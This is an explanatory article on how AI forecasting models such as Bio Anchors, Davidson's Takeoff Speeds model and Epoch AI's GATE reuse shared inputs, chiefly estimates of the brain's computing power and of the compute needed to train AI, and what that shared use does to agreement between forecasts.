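# Shared inputs in AI forecasting models: how a few published estimates recur, and what that does to agreement between forecasts

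## How AI forecasting models are built and where their numbers come from

AI forecasting models are calculations that estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, or how fast it will improve around that point. Two common milestones are transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

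Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, reviewed the published forecasts and separated those produced by an explicit calculation from those based on people's judgment, such as surveys and prediction platforms. Some of the calculations use almost no information about the technology. One treats AI research so far as a run of failed trials and estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed. Its median, the year by which the forecast gives even odds, is after 2100. By contrast, the models that have most shaped the debate rely mainly on the amount of computation used to train an AI system.

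### A date from three numbers

Researchers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3e23 FLOP (a 3 followed by 23 zeros). Numbers this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

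Raw FLOP counts are hard to compare across years because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. The models account for this algorithmic progress by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software doing the work of ten with 2020 software.

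A compute-based forecast then needs a training requirement R, the effective compute that the modeller assumes is enough to train human-level or transformative AI. It needs C, the effective compute of today's largest training run. And it needs g, the speed at which C grows, in orders of magnitude a year. If growth is steady, the largest run after t years uses C × 10^(g × t), and the forecast date is the year in which that reaches R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula:

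years = (log10 R − log10 C) / g

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accurately describes this step as "simple division". Estimating the inputs is harder. Even g combines growth in spending on the largest run, in the FLOP that chips deliver per dollar, and in the efficiency of algorithms. Davidson writes effective compute as the product of these three factors, and since logarithms turn products into sums, g is the sum of their growth rates.

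If C is GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020 and R is 1e36, Davidson's median for training AGI with 2020 algorithms, the gap is about 12.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes to the two best-known forecasts of the early 2020s, then g is the base-10 logarithm of 3.6, or 0.556. Dividing the gap by g gives about 22.5 years, which puts AGI around the end of 2042.

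Overestimating the requirement R tenfold delays this date by only 1/0.556 years, or about 1.8 years. Errors in the starting point also have a small effect; the retrospective rounds GPT-3's training compute to 1e23, which alone would add ten months. Errors in g matter more, because g divides the whole gap. At 10.7-fold a year, the rate the retrospective takes from Epoch AI's later data, the gap closes in about 12 years instead of 22.5, and a tenfold error in R then moves the date by slightly less than one year.

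In real models, g changes over time. Davidson expects growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can still raise the share of the world's AI chips they put into one training run, and about 0.4 once they can't. Modellers can also use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they give each uncertain input a range of likely values. A computer draws one value for each input at random and calculates the resulting date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the dates is the forecast.

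### Four models

Most of this work descends from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft report known in the field as Bio Anchors and written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cotra treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and estimates when a developer could afford that much. She bases the amount on six biological comparisons, or anchors, including the computation a single brain performs while growing up and the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. To project what developers could afford, she extrapolates the three trends that make up g. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* reports the resulting probability of transformative AI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Earlier forecasters had also used the brain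 to estimate a date, but Cotra put a probability distribution over the computation required and compared it with a projection of what developers could pay for.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra told readers that her quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had spent most of her effort on the structure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, pointed out that the model also used single fixed values for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, so its range of dates left out much of the uncertainty about them. Even a wide range of dates can be too narrow if it reflects uncertainty about only one input.

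Davidson's report, also for Open Philanthropy, adds a feedback loop to Bio Anchors. Once AI can do part of the work of AI research, progress speeds up, so g rises as C gets closer to R. He calls his simulation of this loop the Full Takeoff Model, but it is also called the Takeoff Speeds model, after the report. Epoch AI helped program it. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, works out what share of tasks AI can do at that level, adds the AI labour to the human research effort, and updates chips, algorithms and spending accordingly. The main output is takeoff time, the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) and AI that could automate all of them.

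Davidson puts the distance between those two points at about 4 orders of magnitude. With human investment alone, and growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, plain division gives 8 years. The full simulation with his best-guess inputs gives 5. The median over the Monte Carlo runs is about 3, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5. The model also gives a date for AGI, with a median of 2043, against the 2053 that he reports for Bio Anchors. (The worked example landed near 2043 too. That is a coincidence, since it had a constant g and no feedback loop.)

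Epoch AI later built its own model, *GATE* (2025), which ties AI development to a model of the whole economy. One module turns investment into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Its additions mostly concern investment. Davidson sets the growth of human investment by informed guess, whereas *GATE* has an imaginary planner choose how much to invest so as to maximise people's consumption over time, with steep extra costs for expanding chip production too quickly. The outputs are paths for growth, investment and the share of automated tasks. Users can change the inputs within set ranges, which for R is 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP. Those eight orders of magnitude would make a difference of about 14 years in the worked example, so uncertainty about R still matters even though each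 factor of ten has a modest effect.

The AI Futures Model was published in December 2025 by the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress released that April. It forecasts dates for milestones from an "automated coder", which could replace an AI project's entire programming staff, to superintelligence. The model keeps effective compute but no longer derives the requirement from the brain. Instead, it uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. The model extrapolates this measure until it reaches the horizon the team guesses would be long enough for an automated coder. It treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. The model predicts full automation of coding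 three to five years later than the team's April model did. The team attributes most of the shift to a better treatment of research automation and a smaller part to new data.

### Four ways to borrow

Nobody has measured most of these inputs well, so modellers borrow published figures from earlier modellers rather than guess. They do this in four ways, which differ in how much of any error in the original figure carries over.

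Modellers sometimes copy a number from earlier work. Davidson uses the Bio Anchors distribution for R unchanged, and he also follows its assumption that training algorithms double in efficiency only every 2.5 years. *GATE* has a default requirement of 1e36.5 FLOP, a rough central value from Cotra. A copied number keeps any errors in the original, and copying can introduce new ones. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms. *GATE* starts in 2025 with software efficiency set to 1, and its entry for the requirement doesn't correct for the five years of algorithmic progress in between, so the requirement appears to be too high.

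A modeller can also adjust a borrowed number. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that the brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra drew on his report for her central figure, then multiplied it by ten because the AI architectures of 2020 seemed unsophisticated compared with the brain. For *GATE*, Epoch AI converted Carlsmith's rate to about 3e22 FLOP a year and raised it to 1e24, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Cotra's figure feeds into an estimate of the compute needed to train an AI system, while Epoch AI's is the compute needed to run one on the hardest tasks. In the same unit, they are 1e16 and roughly 3e16 FLOP/s. A reader who didn't know that both derive from Carlsmith's estimate might think that one confirmed the other. If his estimate is ten times too high and the adjustments are sound, both figures are ten times too high.

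The third way is to reuse a method with new numbers. *GATE* includes a version of Davidson's gap between partial and full automation, but its default values imply a gap of about 6 orders of magnitude, while his is 4. An error in his figure would therefore not carry over to *GATE*, but both models assume that AI capability depends on effective compute and that better algorithms simply multiply it. Davidson lists this assumption among the limitations of his framework, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* that the model reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension. If the assumption is false, both models would be less reliable, even with carefully chosen values.

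Finally, two groups can fit their own curves to the same data. METR extrapolated its time-horizon measurements as an exponential. The AI Futures team fits the same measurements but allows the growth rate to increase. It argues that an AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. This is the hardest kind of borrowing to spot, because each group does its own analysis and their forecasts can be years apart. Still, if METR's tasks were easier for AI than ordinary work of the same length, both curves would make AI look closer to doing that work than it is.

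### Counting forecasts and counting evidence

A shared input is a figure that two or more models take from the same publication or the same data. Shared error is the part of the models' error that comes from a shared input, and it shifts all their results in the same direction. Suppose two models use an R that is a thousand times too high. At the growth rate in the worked example, each gives a date 5.4 years too late, so their average is also 5.4 years too late. If the modellers had estimated R separately, their errors might have been in opposite directions, and averaging the dates would have reduced the error.

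The medians of Cotra and Davidson are ten years apart. Davidson attributes the gap to higher maximum spending, the speed-up from AI automation, and the chance that developers could reach full automation sooner by using huge amounts of computing power to run AI systems. The two models differ on these points, but they share one estimate of R and nearly the same estimate of algorithmic progress, which both badly underestimated, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

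Forecasts based on judgment also borrow from the models. In its review of forecasts, Epoch AI lists Bio Anchors with a median of 2052, and its staff gave that model half of the total weight among the model-based forecasts. The judgment-based forecasts in the review include Cotra's personal update of 2022, with a median of 2040, which she derived from the same model with revised inputs. They also include a forecast of about 2060 by Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the review. The review's tables list these three forecasts separately. When forecasts like these agree, the number of separate pieces of evidence behind them depends on which inputs they share, how wrong those inputs are, and how far each date moves when an input changes.

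## The estimate of the brain's computing power

People were estimating the brain's computing power long before anyone tried to estimate the compute needed to train an AI system. The best-known early figures come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used them to predict when computer hardware would match a brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) traces how they and others arrived at their numbers.

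Moravec began with the retina, the layer of tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. In 1988 he estimated that it performs 1e9 calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion, and scaled this up to 1e14 for the whole brain. Kurzweil used several methods. In 1999 he multiplied roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second each to get 2e16. In 2005 he used a simulation of part of the cerebellum that needed 1e8 calculations per second to reproduce 10,000 neurons. At that rate, a brain of 1e11 neurons would need 1e15.

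In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy a brain in software at different levels of detail. They estimated that a coarse model of populations of neurons would need 1e15 FLOP/s, while simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would need 1e43. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, the consensus was that the right level of detail would need between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s. The difference of 28 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest estimates comes entirely from how much of the biology the modeller thinks matters.

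Most of the other early estimates multiply the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, by the rate at which signals cross them. Carlsmith lists nine of these, running from about 1e12 to 1e17, and finds that they differ mainly in the counts they start from. He calls their usefulness "strongly correlated" because an error in the basic approach would make all nine wrong.

### What Carlsmith concluded

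Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks it "more likely than not" that a computer running at 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance on tasks if it had suitable software, though he warns that such software could be very difficult to write. He puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

Carlsmith's estimate is a claim about how much computing power is enough. If a bridge stands with 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but 50,000 might have been too. He therefore says he isn't estimating the minimum, or a number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, a phrase he thinks has no clear meaning without further explanation. Later users have mostly dropped the distinction. Epoch AI's *GATE*, for instance, cites him for what the brain "does the equivalent of".

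Carlsmith gives most weight to his mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to model signalling between brain cells. A human brain has about 1e11 neurons, which signal by electrical pulses called spikes, and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. He assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives a total of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes reaching synapses each second.

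The next step is to estimate how much computation each spike requires when it arrives at a synapse. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP to cover complications such as changes in a synapse's effect over some 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimates would take 40 FLOP to model. The result is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 3e14 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP, or about 1e15 FLOP/s.

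The firing rate is lower than in much of the earlier work, which often assumed about 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith bases the lower rate mostly on the brain's energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With 100 spikes a second and the other two middle values unchanged, the estimate would have been 3e17.

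A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, so this part can take as much computation as the synapses. A simple spiking model takes about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents in a neuron, takes about 1e17. A deep neural network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate one type of neuron in detail would take about 1e21. Carlsmith's range stops at Hodgkin-Huxley, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detailed than necessary. That choice affects his answer more than the synapse count or the firing rate, each of which is uncertain by about one order of magnitude.

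### The other three methods, and the counts they share

Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives ranges for all four methods. The last column below lists the biological measurements each method needs.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Biological measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 1e13 to 1e17 | Synapse count, firing rate |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina figure | 1e12 to 1e15 | Size of the retina relative to the brain |
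| Functional, from neural-network models of the retina | 1e16 to 1e20 | Size of the retina relative to the brain |
| Functional, from image classifiers | 1e13 to 3e17 | Visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons |
| Limit | At most 7e21 | The brain's power use, about 20 watts |
| Communication, from AI Impacts | 1e16 to 3e17 | Synapse count, firing rate |

The functional method takes the compute used by an artificial system that does the job of some part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. One image classifier needs 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. To scale this up, Carlsmith must guess how much of the visual cortex does this kind of work and how much more compute a classifier would need to match a person fully. His middle case uses 1% and a factor of 100, numbers he calls "very made-up".

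The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, to calculate how many FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on the power the brain uses. The result isn't a strict ceiling, since the brain might compute in ways that erase fewer bits than standard FLOP do. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, found that supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every connection they can traverse per second, and applied that ratio to the brain.

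This last estimate shares inputs with the mechanistic one. AI Impacts treats each spike reaching a synapse as one traversal, so it also measures the brain's communication by multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate. It uses 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and Carlsmith took his own firing rate partly from that range of rates. The two methods differ only in the final multiplier, so a synapse count that is three times too high would make both estimates three times too high.

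The limit method doesn't use the synapse count, but it does use the brain's energy budget, which also lies behind the low firing rate in the mechanistic method. Its ceiling is almost seven orders of magnitude above 1e15, so it can't do much to confirm that figure. The functional estimates are the best candidates for independent support, because they mostly rest on how much compute artificial systems need. Eric Drexler's 2019 estimate belongs with them. He compared deep learning systems for images, speech and translation with the brain and concluded that 1e15 was sufficient. But the functional estimates in the table run from 1e12 to 1e20, and Carlsmith gives them less weight than the mechanistic range, so they do little more than make it less likely that 1e15 is wildly wrong.

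At least one later estimate, made from different sources, also centres near 1e15. Someone who had spent a few months on the question reported it in an online discussion. The claim is informal, but it is still some evidence for the figure.

### Higher and lower estimates

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, estimated the brain's computing power at 1e21 FLOP/s and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. He multiplied 86 billion neurons by 200 updates a second and 10,000 synapses per neuron. He then multiplied by 250 for the branches of each neuron's dendrites, the tree-like structures that receive its inputs, because a branch can produce spikes of its own. Finally, he multiplied by five twice, once for synapses and once for branches, to account for the lingering effects of the five most recent updates. The product is 1.075e21. Dettmers thought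 even this was too low, since it leaves out processing by proteins and changes in gene activity.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that multiplying synapses by branches can't be right, because it counts a calculation for every possible pair even though most synapses aren't on any given branch. A simulation could process the synapses, then the branches, and add the two amounts of computation. It could also keep track of the past with a few running values, which reduces the factor of 25 for recent updates to roughly one. Most synapses are also inactive at any given moment, which lowers the estimate by another factor of ten or so. Together these corrections lower it about 50,000-fold.

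That would leave about 2e16, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat this figure as his estimate. He had no estimate of his own and deferred to Carlsmith's report. His reply therefore removes an argument for 1e21 without adding a new one for 1e15. It also doesn't rule out a high figure, since the estimate based on a network that imitates a single neuron reaches 1e21 without Dettmers's multiplication. On the processes that Dettmers left out, Carlsmith's best guess is that the signalling mechanisms beyond ordinary spikes are slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to what the brain does.

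Carlsmith's own work gives a good deal of support to the complaint that 1e15 is 10 to 100 times too high. The brain is noisy and redundant, and evolution couldn't redesign it from scratch, so matching what it does may not require modelling every neuron. The same counting method might also overestimate the FLOP/s of a human-made computer. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a graphics chip of the time, which would suggest 1e14 or less. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more compelling than those for going above it, but warns that his choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what human-level AI needs. On that view, AI could need less than 1e15 even if that figure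 is right for the brain.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from misreading. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes Carlsmith's four methods as converging on a range of 1e15 to 1e21. In his report, 1e15 is probably enough and 1e21 is very probably more than enough. Treating them as the ends of a range puts the midpoint, on a log scale, at 1e18, which is a thousand times his median for the type of brain model he thinks fits the evidence best.

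### From the brain to a model's size and a lifetime total

Carlsmith's brain estimate and Cotra's forecast, the first big one to use it, were developed alongside each other. Carlsmith's project began with arguments from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Cotra credits discussions with Amodei and Christiano for hers. Carlsmith says he counted FLOP/s, rather than memory or another resource, mainly because Cotra's framework needed FLOP/s.

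Cotra's figure of 1e16 FLOP for a transformative model is per subjective second, meaning per second of work at human speed. She uses it to estimate how many parameters the model has, which are the values a neural network learns in training. Networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects 0.1 to 10 of these passes a second to be enough. That implies 1e13 to 1e17 parameters, and she centres her distribution on 3e14.

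She notes that this parameter count is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The two should be close, because the brain figure came from multiplying synapses by firing rate and FLOP per spike, and she gets parameters by dividing by much the same quantities. One of her three reasons for the number of passes is Carlsmith's firing rate; the other two are how fast people speak and read and how fast they react.

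Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, so a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs roughly 1e24 FLOP by the age of 30. According to *GATE*, training Google's Gemini Ultra took about 5e25 FLOP, fifty times as much, yet the model could not do everything a 30-year-old can. If 1e15 is about right, the brain either learns far more efficiently than Gemini Ultra did or starts with a great deal built in.

*GATE* also uses the lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP to estimate how efficient AI software could become. Davidson's median training requirement of 1e36 FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude higher, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI weighed this against other rough arguments and capped the range at eight orders of magnitude, so the brain figure has little influence here.

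### The cost of running an AI worker

A takeoff forecast also needs an estimate of how much compute an AI uses while it runs. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, Davidson points out that a chip performing 1e14 FLOP/s rented for about $1 an hour. Ten such chips reach 1e15 FLOP/s, so one could "run a human brain" for $10 an hour. Davidson calls 1e15 "a standard median estimate" three years after Carlsmith's tentative conclusion. His simulation assumes that AGI needs more compute to run, about 1.7e16 FLOP/s.

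*GATE* estimates the compute needed to run each task for a year. For the easiest tasks, Epoch AI used early character recognition, at about a million FLOP per character and 20 characters a second, and rounded the result up to 1e15 FLOP a year. The hardest tasks need 1e24 FLOP a year, the figure Epoch AI reached by raising Carlsmith's estimate. Both numbers are easy to confuse with others in this literature. The 1e15 figure is unrelated to the estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain, and the 1e24 figure is the compute needed to run a task for a year, not Cotra's lifetime total.

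Davidson's 1.7e16 lies between the two adjusted versions of Carlsmith's figure, 1e16 in Bio Anchors and about 3e16 in GATE. Davidson cites the same 1e15 for the brain, so his value adds little support to theirs. All three values are higher than Carlsmith's, although he thought the evidence leaned toward a figure lower than his own. These views are compatible because Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which AI developers may not find.

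### What an error would do

An error in the brain figure shifts the arrival date by changing the training requirement. If the requirement is proportional to the brain figure, as the lifetime total is, a tenfold error moves the date by one to two years, the same shift calculated earlier for a tenfold change in the requirement.

The effect is larger in Cotra's main calculation. Training compute depends on the FLOP the model uses per second and on the amount of training data, and the data requirement rises with the number of parameters. Both the FLOP and the parameters are derived from the brain figure, so an error in that figure affects both. If data must grow in proportion to parameters, a tenfold error in the brain figure becomes a hundredfold error in the compute requirement, equivalent to 3.6 years of growth if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The effect is smaller if data can grow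 more slowly. With proportional data growth, the whole mechanistic range, from 1e13 to 1e17, corresponds to about 14 years at 3.6-fold a year and 8 years at 10.7-fold.

An error in the estimate changes the number of AI workers proportionally, with no growth rate to reduce its effect, because that number is the available compute divided by the compute needed to run one worker. *GATE* starts in 2025 with 1e28 FLOP a year for running AI systems. At 1e24 FLOP per worker per year, this would support 10,000 workers on the hardest tasks, if AI could do them. At Carlsmith's unadjusted rate, it would support about 330,000. Epoch AI allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction, which gives a range of 100 to a million workers. In Davidson's model, the number of workers affects the speed of takeoff, because he counts a task as fully automated only when there is enough compute to replace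 everyone who does it.

Whether the difference matters depends on how much compute it takes to train AGI. A working year of 250 eight-hour days is 7.2 million seconds, so an AI worker running at 1.7e16 FLOP/s uses about 1.2e23 FLOP a year. If training takes 1e36 FLOP, the same amount of compute could run AI workers for about 8 trillion working years, leaving aside later improvements in software. A tenfold error in the FLOP/s estimate would hardly matter in that case, since AI workers would vastly outnumber people either way. But if 1e29 FLOP is enough, the same calculation gives about 800,000 working years, and a tenfold error could decide whether AI adds the equivalent of a large research field or of a small country's workforce.

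All of this holds the training requirement fixed while the compute needed to run each copy of the AI changes. If the brain estimate is ten times too high, and the training requirement was derived from it in Cotra's way, the requirement could be a hundred times too high. AGI would then arrive earlier, but on much less hardware. That hardware would run a tenth as many copies as the original figures imply, even though each copy would need less compute. The Takeoff Speeds model and *GATE* set the two inputs separately, so a user who lowers only the compute per copy will see ten times as many workers. Correcting the brain estimate in both inputs could instead have given a tenth as many when AGI arrives.

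## The estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI

A forecaster can guess the size of a human-level model from an estimate of the brain's computing power. The training requirement also depends on how much experience the model needs, and biological comparisons give enormously different answers. A person learns a profession within about thirty years, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that can learn so quickly. Cotra calculated a requirement from each of her six anchors, gave each a probability and combined them. All her figures are for training with the algorithms of 2020.

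### The six anchors

Three of the anchors treat the future system as an ordinary neural network, scaled up until it uses about as much computation as a brain. For these, Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, about 1e16 FLOP. D is the number of data points. She expects D to grow with the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI defines as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. That might be a second's worth for predicting the next word of a sentence, or years' worth for learning to run a long project.

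The horizon is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she considers anything from one second to several years plausible. She splits the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. For the medium horizon, the estimate is roughly 1e16 FLOP per second × 3e4 seconds × 1e14 data points, or 3e34 FLOP.

The case for short horizons is that a model trained to predict what comes next may pick up most longer-range skills along the way. The case for long ones is that evolution selected people for learning new skills over months and years, and developers may have to train for the same ability. In practice training would mix horizons, so Cotra tries a simple rule in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Nobody has measured this share, and lowering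 it from 80% to 20% lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

The genome anchor keeps the 1e16 FLOP per second and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but reduces the parameter count to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and developers might do the same. Cotra has doubts about this because the same reasoning, applied to a mouse, implies that about $2.25 million would have been enough in 2020 to train a system that picks up new video games as well as a person does, and nobody had managed it.

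The lifetime anchor starts from the 1e24 FLOP that a human brain performs by adulthood. Cotra multiplies this by about a thousand, a factor she settled on "somewhat arbitrarily". One of her reasons is that existing systems needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, on about 10,000 lifetimes of play.

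For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that about 1e21 creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the typical one resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she puts at 10,000 FLOP/s. That makes 1e25 FLOP every second for 1e16 seconds, or 1e41. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the figure as 1e45, which is ten thousand times too high.)

| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
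|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing to adulthood | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback within months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
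| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

### One distribution from six anchors

Before combining the anchors, Cotra rules out values below the 1e23 FLOP that trained AlphaStar and discounts values up to 1e27 on a sliding scale. She argues that if 1e23 FLOP were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. This adjustment removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median from 1e27 to the 1e28 in the table, but changes the other anchors little.

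She sets several of the weights by asking how likely it is that a given amount of compute, or less, would be enough. She puts 90% on the evolution anchor or one that needs less compute, 80% on the long-horizon network or one that needs less, and 35% on the three lowest anchors together. The medium-horizon network, which she considers the most likely, gets 30%, and the long-horizon network gets the remaining 15% of the 80%. She admits that these judgments depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She could see someone defending a 25% chance, instead of her 10%, that even evolution's compute would be too little.

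The combined distribution is a weighted sum. For any amount of compute x, the chance that x is enough is

P(x is enough) = 0.05 × P(enough if the lifetime anchor is right) + 0.20 × P(enough if the short-horizon anchor is right) + …

and so on through the six anchors. The last 10% adds nothing at any level, because Cotra assumes that if evolution's compute is too little, transformative AI won't arrive this century. Adding up the weights from the cheapest anchor gives 35% after the genome and 65% after the medium-horizon network, so the halfway point should lie close to the medium-horizon median. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts the combined median at 1e35.

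The six estimates are not independent, because the five anchors that require the least compute, with 80% of the weight, all use the same figure for the human brain. If that figure is ten times too high, the lifetime and genome medians are also ten times too high, and the neural-network medians are about sixty times too high because the error enters their calculation twice. The evolution anchor doesn't use the brain figure, but it depends on a guess about worms.

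### From 1e35 to 1e36.5

Davidson describes his distribution as the same as Cotra's, but he adjusts it in two ways for his Monte Carlo simulation. He multiplies the compute requirement by ten, because AGI is a more demanding target than transformative AI, and he cuts the chance of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. The first adjustment raises the median from 1e35 to 1e36, which is also his best guess when he runs the model once with fixed values.

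He also compares the dates that the two models give for the same requirement:

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Bio Anchors | Takeoff Speeds model |
|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the compute requirement a million-fold delays the Bio Anchors forecast by 19 years and the forecast from Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model by 12. The delay is smaller in Davidson's model because AI that falls well short of AGI already speeds up research, and he assumes that a higher requirement widens the compute gap between such AI and AGI.

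The requirement matters even more for the length of takeoff, and he ranks it as the most important input there. If training AGI takes relatively little compute, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's AI chips when AI starts to have large effects. Developers could then get most of the remaining compute they need very quickly by giving that run a larger share.

*GATE* uses a default of 1e36.5 FLOP, which Epoch AI justifies as a rough central estimate from Cotra. This is about thirty times the combined median of 1e35, although some of the difference may come from the target, since the *GATE* figure is for AI that can automate every task. The range users can enter, 1e33 to 1e41, also comes from Cotra's distribution, but it excludes the medians of her two lowest anchors, which together have a quarter of the weight, so a user who thinks short-horizon training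 would be enough can't enter the requirement it implies.

The default also leaves out algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025. If efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, as Davidson assumes, the requirement should be four times lower. If it tripled every year, the rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI's own data, the requirement should be about 240 times lower, and the default would be about 1e34 in *GATE*'s units.

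### The FLOP gap

Davidson's effective FLOP gap is the increase in training compute needed to go from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, from 1e32 FLOP for 20% of tasks to 1e36 FLOP for all of them.

His evidence supports different sizes for the gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggest a gap of about two orders of magnitude. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120, though he calls this extrapolation heroic. Practical obstacles also favour a small gap. If firms find it hard to hand over only part of a job to AI, a system that can readily take on 20% of the work may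 have to be nearly good enough to do all of it.

The rest of the evidence comes from Bio Anchors. If short-horizon training is enough for a fifth of tasks and the rest need long horizons, Davidson puts the gap above five orders of magnitude. He also doubts that a system trained with 1e27 effective FLOP could perform 20% of tasks, so if AGI requires 1e36, the gap must be less than nine orders. If AGI required 1e31, the same argument would cap the gap at four. Davidson's gap therefore depends partly on a shared input, because lowering Cotra's estimate of the requirement would also lower the range of gaps he could reasonably consider.

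The connection is tighter in *GATE*, which defines the gap as a fraction of the distance still to go:

gap fraction = (C(100%) − C(20%)) / (C(100%) − C(start))

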